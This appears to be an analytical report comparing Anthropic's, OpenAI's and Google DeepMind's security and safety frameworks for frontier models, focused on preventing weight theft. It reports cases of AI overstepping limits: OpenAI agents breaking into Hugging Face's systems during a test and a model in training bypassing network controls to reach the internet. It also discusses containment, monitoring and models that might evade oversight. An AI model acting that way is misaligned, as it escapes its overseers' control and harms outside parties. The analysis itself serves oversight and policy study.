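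Anthropic still uses its ASL-3 protections but now promises less about them. Under version 2.2, it had to show that it was highly protected against most attackers or restrict its models. In the roadmap, Anthropic says that its protections will be "at least as rigorous" as those of February 2026 and that it hopes and expects them to remain sufficient, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is honest, since no company can guarantee that its defences will hold against attackers who keep improving. Still, Anthropic has gone from promising a result to promising a level of effort, and it could keep the new promise even if attackers overtake today's controls and its models become easier to steal.

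Anthropic also dropped its fixed obligation to pause. Under earlier versions of the policy, the company would have had to pause if it couldn't provide the required protections. In April 2026, readers' comments led Anthropic to state more clearly, in version 3.1, that it remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it, though that freedom was never in doubt.

### Would stronger security need rivals to act too?

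Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and away from regulation. And some protections at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide alone, a point for which it cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach. The company could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

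SL5 is a convenient example because it is the hardest level on RAND's scale. But for the most powerful research models, version 2.2 explicitly required at least protection against state-level attackers, which SL4 might satisfy. SL4 was also out of reach in 2024, though by less, and RAND's 2026 data-centre design has since made even SL5 look more achievable, at least for running finished models.

The argument about rivals, a version of Google DeepMind's collective-action problem, depends on how similar their models are to Anthropic's. If Anthropic's model is clearly ahead, nobody can steal the same abilities from another developer, so Anthropic's security matters a great deal. A more serious problem is that strict isolation slows research, so a developer that adopts it alone might lose its lead to a less careful one.

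The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent critic of AI companies, answered that the companies helped create the race they now give as an excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals Rather Than Delay*, which draws on Axios reporting, summarises his view that the companies spent years stalling meaningful regulation. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

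This is a good criticism of the industry, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic should do now. Even a company that helped cause a race may be right that stopping alone wouldn't end it. Anthropic has also asked for legislation. Its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that frontier developers secure their whole development environment against threats from outside and inside the company, and named well-resourced states among the likely attackers. That is broader than ASL-3, which left out both targeted attacks by states and the employees with access to the weights.

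Another objection to replacing requirements with publicity is that Anthropic may continue training even if a Risk Report shows that its security falls short of what it recommends. Publicity works only if someone with influence over the company, such as its customers, employees or a government, reacts to the report. But the old rule was less absolute than it sounded, because it had the footnote about rivals and Anthropic could judge its own compliance.

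### How have the roadmap's goals fared?

The roadmap's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Together, the improvements would amount to "major hardening" of Anthropic's internal systems against attempts to steal weights or tamper with training. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of the platforms its software runs on, because it was building more data centres of its own. Anthropic redacted parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees can read the complete version. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic has met a goal that allows some items to remain unfinished.

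A second set of goals concerns what Anthropic calls "moonshot" research into unusually strong security. The company had launched two projects by April 2026. One was to build a prototype of an isolated research environment, to find out how Anthropic's work would change under extreme security. The other was to develop a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of weights, which would make it harder to tamper with a model's answers unnoticed.

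In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of both projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026. It wanted to put the people and resources into the hardening work, which it thought would improve safety more over the next few months. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". The change seems sensible, but it also shows how a roadmap differs from a requirement, because Anthropic could move the date ten days before the deadline and only had to explain why.

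On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the isolation goal. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not given the prototypes matching physical security, because it chose to focus on other work. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun introducing them into its working systems, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic has therefore tested how people could work under isolation, but it still has to build an isolated laboratory that could withstand an attack.

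Anthropic got further with its project on verifying outputs, building a prototype that works on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing the prototype, it began cryptographically signing all the text that passes between its models internally. The signing had already caught one rare fault, which turned out to be harmless.

The company also aims, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, meaning both people and AI systems. If the monitoring works, it would help protect against the employees whom ASL-3 leaves out. Anthropic completed a separate red-teaming goal in October, but that work tested the filters against biological weapons and gives little evidence of how hard it is to steal a model.

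A model that would once have required protection against state-level attackers could arrive months before Anthropic's main security target is due. Anthropic thinks that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have needed at least ASL-4 security. In its roadmap, Anthropic says only that it expects to have achieved most of its goals by early 2027, including the two research projects and the internal monitoring. The hardening programme isn't due until July, though some of it will no doubt be finished earlier.

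### The November 2026 delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argued that developers had to slow down enough to proceed safely. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (Mathur) reported that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

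Everything known about the accompanying security work comes from the company. Amodei said that Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and would move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Protecting those secrets would go beyond ASL-3, which covered only the theft of weights. The change also seems quick, since in May the company doubted whether isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, though a "highly restricted" cluster may be much less isolated than the networks it had in mind then.

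Amodei also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count alone is weak evidence of either good or bad security, because an outsider can't tell from it how many of the issues could have helped someone reach the weights, or how many the company has yet to find. He described the scale as typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. If so, other developers probably had similar numbers of flaws, and those that haven't searched as hard still have them.

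Other measures included using Claude to help replace outside software with Anthropic's own. This reduces the risk from a compromised supplier, but the new code will have its own flaws. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

The delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage if, as Amodei said, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. It is also some evidence against the strongest version of the argument about rivals, since Anthropic accepted a six-week delay without waiting for them. But the company kept control of the terms. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks as Dario Amodei* reported that smaller-scale research would continue and that Anthropic might extend the delay if it had not made satisfactory progress by January. Under version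 2.2, failing to meet a published standard would have stopped training, whereas this time Anthropic decided for itself that its security needed to improve and will decide when it has improved enough.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the company would discover that it was wrong. Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. He wants the law to require developers to assess security risks before they train a new frontier model, and to let regulators stop the training if the risks are unacceptable.

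## What does OpenAI promise, and what happened when a model reached its highest level?

OpenAI promises stronger security for dangerous models in both versions of its Preparedness Framework, the December 2023 beta and version 2 from April 2025, but doesn't say which attackers that security has to stop. For models at the top level, Critical, version 2 also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate protections. In August 2026, the company said that a model called Astra might have reached that level. It paused some of the work on Astra, continued the rest, and released the model four weeks later.

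### From the beta to version 2

In the beta, OpenAI (2023) rated each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It rated each model with and without safeguards, and based its security requirements on the rating without them. That makes sense because a thief can remove most safeguards from a stolen model.

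Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI no longer gives two ratings, but it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, which is close to what someone who stole the model would have.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
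| Trigger for stronger security | "High" risk before safeguards, reached or forecast | High capability |
| Goal | Stop anyone getting round the safeguards by exfiltration | Protect against "external and internal adversaries" |
| Assets named | Model weights and algorithmic secrets | Systems, data and access to models |
| Measures | Three examples of what OpenAI "might" need | Sixteen practices that OpenAI "will require" |
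| Who judges the security | OpenAI's security team | A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders advises, and the chief executive or a delegate decides |
| At the top level | Further development only if safeguards bring the risk down to "high" | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate protections |

The beta was clearer than version 2 about what OpenAI was protecting. Its examples included giving only a short list of named people access to weights and algorithmic secrets, and running the model only in restricted environments. Version 2 lists many more measures, but its security appendix never mentions weights, algorithmic secrets or exfiltration. The phrase "systems and data" presumably covers them.

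OpenAI's High security standard has the same list of controls in all three areas, although a state has much more reason to steal a model that speeds up AI research than one that helps novices make known pathogens. In self-improvement, a model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Version 2 requires only security for such a model, whereas in the other two areas it also requires safeguards against misuse.

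### The sixteen controls for High

The practices in version 2 fall into six groups, from threat modelling to auditing. The last column of the table gives the most specific item in each group.

| Practice | What OpenAI commits to | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Identify and reduce risks from external and internal threats | Attackers, in the broadest terms |
| Review of threat models | Update them regularly | An aim |
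| Validation | Regular internal and external assessments, with reports to leadership | A measure |
| Layered defence | Physical security, divided networks, isolated workloads, encryption | Measures |
| Zero trust | "Embrace" the principle that no user or device is trusted automatically | An aim |
| Least privilege | Access only as the job requires, with strong multi-factor login | A measure |
| Identity and devices | Multi-factor login, managed devices, logged access | Measures |
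| Secure development | Automated code analysis, security reviews, penetration tests | Measures |
| Change management | Records, a way to undo changes, and approval by several people for critical infrastructure | Measures |
| Supply chain | Buy from "reputable sources" and keep vetting suppliers | An aim |
| Incident response | Continuous monitoring, with staff on call at all hours | A measure |
| Vulnerability management | Fix known flaws through "consistent patching" | An aim |
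| Red-teaming | Simulated attacks and rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Measures |
| Independent audits | Regular checks by third-party auditors | A measure |
| Transparency | Share findings internally and summarise them publicly | A measure |
| Oversight | Management oversees the security programme | An aim |

By this count, ten of the sixteen practices specify a measure and five specify only an aim. Only the practice on threat models mentions attackers, and it doesn't distinguish an amateur from an intelligence service. None specifies an outcome, such as stopping most criminal groups. The practices on red-teaming and audits come closest because they mention "resilience" and "robustness", but they don't specify how much of either is enough.

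Even the measures OpenAI promises lack detail. It sets no deadline for installing a critical update, whereas RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows seven days. OpenAI also doesn't say how many layers of defence it needs or how often auditors must visit.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, adopted this list word for word. Even if the developer followed all sixteen practices, an engineer with legitimate access to the weights could log in from a managed laptop, copy them and walk out. The logs should record the copying, and somebody on call might notice in time. But the list contains no explicit limit on outgoing data, and under it access only "may require" a second person's approval.

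Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, has criticised the High standard as vague. The standard does seem vague about how strong the security must be, since a company that could stop only amateurs and one that could stop a foreign state could both claim to meet it. It is less vague about security practices, since an auditor could check whether OpenAI uses multi-factor login or has staff on call at night.

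OpenAI says only that its security practices "align with" outside standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53. It could point to those standards for the missing detail, but they were not written for the theft of model weights. Anthropic has published a list of the attackers it means to stop. OpenAI could do the same without giving much away, even if a detailed description of its security would help attackers.

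It is also not entirely clear how binding the sixteen practices are. OpenAI says it "will require" them, but lists them in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards and controls, which it introduces as examples of its thinking. The "will require" wording should probably count for more, because it refers specifically to the security list.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in the announcement "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

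The newer document is more specific about model weights. OpenAI says it encrypts them in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access through multi-factor login, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. It also inspects the buildings that house them. When authorised staff access the weights through an interface, OpenAI limits how fast they can use it.

OpenAI guards against insiders by screening and training its employees and contractors and by looking for unusual activity on its systems. It runs models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) that restrict outgoing connections by default. Together these measures would make the theft in the Heron example much harder. OpenAI also reports ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, which are more thorough than Type I.

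The document written for regulators still names no class of outside attacker. OpenAI sorts cyber abilities into three tiers and applies the same security measures to all of them. The top tier has almost exactly the same definition as Critical in version 2, but it doesn't require a halt. OpenAI may approve further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The document doesn't mention OpenAI's promise to stop at this level.

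### The rule for Critical models

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The wording for the other two areas is nearly identical. OpenAI had not written such a standard by April 2025, so version 2 requires a halt instead.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can pass either of two tests without much human help. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks for them. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. The beta's first test was much harder to meet because it required finding such flaws "across all software projects". OpenAI lowered this to "many" systems, which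 made the halt more likely to apply.

The rule is loose in several ways. It requires OpenAI to have "specified" the standard, which could mean only writing one down. A separate passage partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Nothing obliges OpenAI to publish the standard, although it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The rule also appears in a table column headed "guidelines".

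Version 2 is stricter than the beta in one respect, because it drops the exception that let work that made a model safer continue at the top level. The omission may be a drafting oversight, since a complete halt would also stop researchers from testing the protections they are supposed to specify.

The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decisions. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but they can decide without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

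Like Anthropic's older policy, version 2 has a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI didn't cite this clause in its posts about Astra.

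### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI changed its security in two stages. The first followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The second began when Astra, which was not involved in the incident, performed much better than earlier models in OpenAI's evaluations.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | Requirements and pauses |
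|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Announced stricter controls and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet them |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
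| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Kept some smaller experimental runs on hold and limited access to the strongest cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Astra was ready for release | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

It was costly to pause reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The new controls were also costly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing needed for monitoring at about 20% of the computing being monitored.

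Under the security requirements described in the same post, any work that runs code written by a model needs stronger isolation. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might have flaws, cut back permanent access rights and began using its own models to test the barriers with simulated attacks. The strictest controls applied to Astra and to all cyber-related work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because they didn't comply, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first.

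OpenAI introduced most of these controls to contain its models, but they should also hinder a human thief by leaving fewer access rights to exploit and fewer ways out of the network.

OpenAI said much less about theft itself. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the post of 7 August, lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the stricter controls. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, adds that OpenAI used encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

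Outsiders can't tell what the new encryption changed, because OpenAI had already said in May that it encrypted its weights. That statement may not have covered checkpoints of unfinished models, since the Governance Framework is mainly about released models. Or the new encryption may be stronger, with fewer people able to unlock it. Outsiders also can't tell whether it would stop a criminal gang or a state from stealing the weights.

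### The missing threat

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) makes the case for releasing a Critical model. OpenAI considers two ways Astra could cause severe harm: someone misuses it, or it takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI does not list theft of the model as a third.

This is a serious omission, because the case for release depends on nobody stealing the weights. OpenAI relies on Astra's refusals, monitoring, filters for cyber misuse and stricter treatment of risky accounts. It also restricts who can use Astra for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

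Of these safeguards, only the refusals would come with a stolen copy, and a thief can remove them with further training. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement applies mainly to the hosted model.

Whoever stole Astra could also use its cyber abilities without passing the model on. OpenAI may well have analysed this risk privately, since it strengthened the protection of the weights. But in its public argument, OpenAI gives no reason to think the protection is strong enough for a model at this level.

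### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra in August, in environments that met the new controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule took effect and what counts as having "specified" a standard.

Read literally, the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI only concluded on 1 September that Astra had done so. But OpenAI says in its Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had done the same with Astra, the halt would have started on 7 August.

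*Path to Astra* never mentions the requirement to halt development until a Critical standard exists. Instead, OpenAI argues that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That is a fair test to apply, because version 2 sets it for Critical models too, but the halt is a separate requirement.

OpenAI's best defence is that the requirements it drew up in August were the Critical standard, though it didn't call them that. Work that met them could then continue and work that didn't had to stop, which is roughly what happened. But OpenAI announced its new controls in the same post as the news that Astra might be Critical, so on this reading the halt could have ended the day it began. The rule would then be a weak constraint, because OpenAI could satisfy it by writing its own requirements, without publishing them all or getting outside approval.

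OpenAI still paused work and accepted delays to some of its most important research. Its clearest departure from version 2 of the framework was rating Astra Critical under the old text, after saying it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI had stated this as an expectation, not a promise, but there was a good reason to write the standard first. A company that sets a standard while a finished product is waiting for release has a strong incentive to choose one the product can meet.

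OpenAI's most complete stop came after the release, in response to an incident rather than the Critical rating. On 20 September, a model in training bypassed the network controls and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the promised rewrite

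In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its second model rated Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as specialised for finding and fixing security flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, the new model produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166 with the same testing system.

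Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* listed further safeguards, including continuous monitoring for misbehaviour by the model and a rule that its riskiest tools accept connections only from approved network addresses. None of these measures would restrict the use of a stolen copy of the model.

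A thief would probably find GPT-6 Cyber more useful than Astra because it has fewer refusals to remove. ETV Bharat reported that in one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them even with the wider access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Much of the protection for a model like GPT-6 Cyber comes from choosing customers carefully, which makes the security of its weights more important.

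As far as the public can see, OpenAI's security standard for Critical models consists of controls mentioned in several posts and a system card. On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite, but no new version seems to have appeared since. In September OpenAI judged Astra by version 2's definition of Critical, and in November it was still using the same two levels.

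The fullest account so far is OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has cut the whole research cluster off from the internet. It presents this as a way to contain the models, but it also makes the cluster harder to steal from.

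These controls are much more concrete than most of the sixteen practices for High, but OpenAI can drop them more easily. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group must review any proposed change to the framework and make a recommendation before the leadership decides. Version 2 sets no such procedure for a practice that OpenAI has described only in a post.

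## What does Google DeepMind promise?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a Frontier Safety Framework that matches each of its main capability thresholds to a level of security, mostly on RAND's scale. Outsiders can therefore tell fairly clearly which attackers the company has in mind. But Google presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and it allows itself weaker security for its own models.

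Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. The table shows the security level for each kind of CCL in the four versions of the framework published so far.

| Dangerous ability | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to make weapons | No level assigned (biology only) | SL2 | SL2 | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | No level assigned | SL2 | SL2 | Level 2+ |
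| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | SL2 | Level 2+ |
| Speeding up AI research | No level assigned | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automating AI research | No level assigned | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), and no later version seems to have appeared.

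### From Google's own scale to RAND's

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* used its own security scale and gave rough equivalents from an early RAND working paper.

| Google's level in 2024 | Main protection | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary industry controls, such as multi-factor login | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models | 3 |
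| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone, unless the business needs it | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Staff with access must use hardened workstations that log what they do | 4 |
| 4 | People generally can't reach the weights at all, and special hardware protects them in use | 5 |

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was the first to specify which security level each Critical Capability Level (CCL) needed. It also switched to RAND's scale of security levels.

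The numbers on the two scales don't match. In 2024, Google's level 2 stopped most staff from reaching the weights on their own, but in the current version that kind of control first appears at level 3. By Google's own rough conversion, even its old level 1 was closer to RAND's SL3 than to the SL2 it later chose for weapons and cyberattacks. Google broke no promise by choosing SL2, but a reader of version 1.0 might have expected stronger security.

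Google follows RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so it decides how to reach each level. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives examples. Level 2 may include physical security, secure storage and control over who can use a model. Level 3 may add measures that prevent "unilateral access" by one person and keep data from leaving. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and better-protected data centres.

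### Why these levels?

Google weighs the damage from a theft against what it calls costs to innovation, and it argues separately for each kind of ability.

For weapons, Google accepts that a theft or leak could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. But it thinks the groups that would gain most from the model, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to be able to steal it. The weakness in this argument, described in the first section, is that the thief and the user may be different people. Google mentions leaks as a danger, but in arguing for its security level it considers only thieves who want to use the model themselves.

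Google concedes that well-resourced states might want a model very good at cyberattacks. It still recommends no protection against those states, because it expects defenders to use AI as well and society to adapt. That may be right in the long run, but until then a state with a stolen model could exploit flaws that defenders haven't yet fixed. Google reasons that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself.

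Models that advance AI research get the highest security levels because a thief could use them to build more powerful ones. In version 3.0, Google added a reason not to go beyond SL3 for a model that only speeds up research. It expects the speed-up to come from several models built into a company's workflows, so the weights of one model would be less useful on their own. This is reasonable, though a rival laboratory may already have much of what it needs in other models and workflows.

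The thresholds that trigger these levels have become less precise. Under version 2.0, a model reached the lower research threshold if it could be used, or had been used, to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 has no such figure and covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, so the acceleration has to happen before the model formally reaches the threshold. The cyber threshold had required a model to cut an attacker's costs by a factor of ten, and Google removed that figure too. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described the revision as sharpening the definitions to pick out the most critical threats. The new wording focuses more on expected harm, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a model has reached a threshold.

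### What does Security Level 2+ add?

RAND's SL2 should stop a professional hacker looking for an easy target, but it doesn't cover insiders. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state.

Google's examples of protections against insiders are dedicated insider-risk teams and background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access. Its examples for outside threats include simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries, active searches for intruders, and a response team available at all hours. Google also mentions checking training data for signs of tampering and processing untrusted inputs in sandboxes. It says the extra measures "may include" these steps, so none of them is strictly required.

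Version 3.1 also broadens the purpose of security from preventing theft of the weights to preventing unauthorised changes to them as well. Here Google's framework goes further than the RAND scale it is modelled on, which doesn't cover sabotage.

Google's Level 2+ covers roughly the same attackers as SL3, but Google promises less about stopping them. Under RAND's definition, a system meets SL3 if it can probably stop those attackers. Google says only that the extra measures in Level 2+ are "designed to address risks from" them. At Level 3, but not at Level 2+, Google also lists measures to prevent unilateral access and to stop data from leaving.

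Suppose an engineer with a grudge wants to steal Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections. At Level 2+, the developer has checked his background, and its insider-risk team may notice that he is behaving oddly. But nothing on Google's list of examples would stop him from copying the weights by himself. At SL3, the theft should be difficult because he can't read the weights directly, and the software he has to use limits how much he can take out.

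It is hard to tell how much of Level 2+ was new to Google. Google lists background checks among the additional measures, but elsewhere in version 3.1 it counts them among its "baseline controls" when explaining why it needs no further protection against employees who might misuse a model's dangerous abilities. Its argument for the weapons level is almost word for word the one it used in version 3.0 to explain why SL2 was enough, and includes no reason for now wanting some protection against stronger attackers.

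Level 2+ is still an improvement on SL2. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the change as especially valuable at a time when companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. Google did little to publicise it, and the note about version 3.1 that it added to the post by Flynn and colleagues doesn't mention Level 2+.

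### Tracked Capability Levels

The note mentions two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. The one for weapons covers the same low- and medium-resourced groups as the CCL but a smaller scale of harm. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, is for a model that might evade basic oversight and undermine human control.

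Google already had alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may soon reach a CCL. When a model reaches a TCL, by contrast, it gets its own risk assessment and, where necessary, extra protections.

TCLs add little to security, though, because Google attaches no security level to either of them. For the stealth threshold, Google only has to judge that its security is adequate. For the weapons threshold, it can apply "the recommended security level", but it doesn't recommend one, so in practice it has to make the same judgement. If Heron reached the weapons TCL, its developer would have to consider security but could decide to leave it unchanged.

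The GovAI reviewer praised TCLs for addressing risks before they become severe, but objected that Google doesn't explain the difference between significant and severe harm. That difference determines whether Google judges a model's security needs case by case or recommends Level 2+.

### Are the levels commitments?

They are recommendations, and Google describes each as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". What comes closest to a commitment is a rule for accepting risk. Under version 3.1, Google will treat a model that has reached a CCL as secure enough for further development or release if one of three things is true:

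1. Google protects the weights at the recommended level.
2. Google "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar abilities or risks.
3. Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

The second condition means that the recommended level isn't a minimum for Google itself. The third could justify not securing the weights at all, since anyone could download them. This makes sense if equally capable models are already free to download, but Google doesn't limit the condition to that case.

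The wording has changed with each version, and not always in the same direction.

| Version | If protections aren't ready | Role of other developers | Rule for accepting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Google "would put on hold" development or release, or add further protocols | None stated | None |
| 2.0 | The response "may involve" a hold | Google's adoption of the framework "may depend" on theirs | None |
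| 3.0 | No mention of a hold | Matching them can make security adequate | Three conditions, given only as examples |
| 3.1 | No mention of a hold | Same as 3.0 | Same three conditions, no longer given as examples |

In version 3.0, Google dropped the warning that it might not follow its own framework unless others adopted something similar, which seems to make its promise firmer. But the same version introduced the comparison with other developers' models as a way to accept less security. Version 3.1 tightened the rule slightly by no longer presenting the conditions as examples. The change probably matters little in practice, since "otherwise" adequate could cover almost anything.

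Google also made it easier to lower a recommended level. In version 2.0, one possible reason was that similar models were widely available and had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, the reason has been that similar publicly available models have "weaker security applied", whether or not there is any sign that those models are fairly harmless.

The timing is also looser. In version 1.0, Google wanted to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under version 3.1, Google does a full assessment before a new model's first external release and tests earlier versions as it sees fit. It may choose specific protections only once the model has reached the threshold because, as it rightly says, it can't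 always anticipate what future models will need. But a model could be stolen before the assessment. Google says it applies protections earlier "where appropriate".

These gaps matter because, for weapons, cyber and manipulation, Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. During development and internal use, its rule for accepting risk requires only security. Google also requires a safety case for its deployment safeguards but not for its security, for which it relies on penetration tests and similar checks.

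It is unclear who makes these decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, while version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI reviewer pointed out that Google doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google's security may well be stronger than the framework requires. The company has long experience defending its systems, and it says its practices may commonly exceed the recommended levels. But Google hasn't promised to keep its security that strong.

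### Could every developer wait for the others?

Google argues that one developer's security benefits society much less if other developers don't match it. Google applies this argument to every security level but stresses it most for SL4, which it says "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

One objection to this rule is that every developer can wait for the others to improve their security. Suppose the developer of Heron and two rivals each have a model that can automate AI research, and all three protect their models at SL2. Google recommends SL4 for such a model. Under a rule like Google's, each company could call its own security adequate because it matches that of the other two. They could make the same claim if all three were at SL1.

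Google can use weak security at other companies to justify weak security of its own, but it wouldn't have to match a rival that moved up to SL4. It also doesn't say whether it would compare its security with that of the best-protected similar model, the worst-protected or the average.

Google's position is more reasonable when anyone can already download a model as capable as Heron. If the other model is instead just poorly secured, someone still has to steal it, and protecting Heron gives thieves one fewer target. Google's wording does not clearly separate these two cases, because a "publicly available" model could be one that customers use through a paid service while its weights stay secret.

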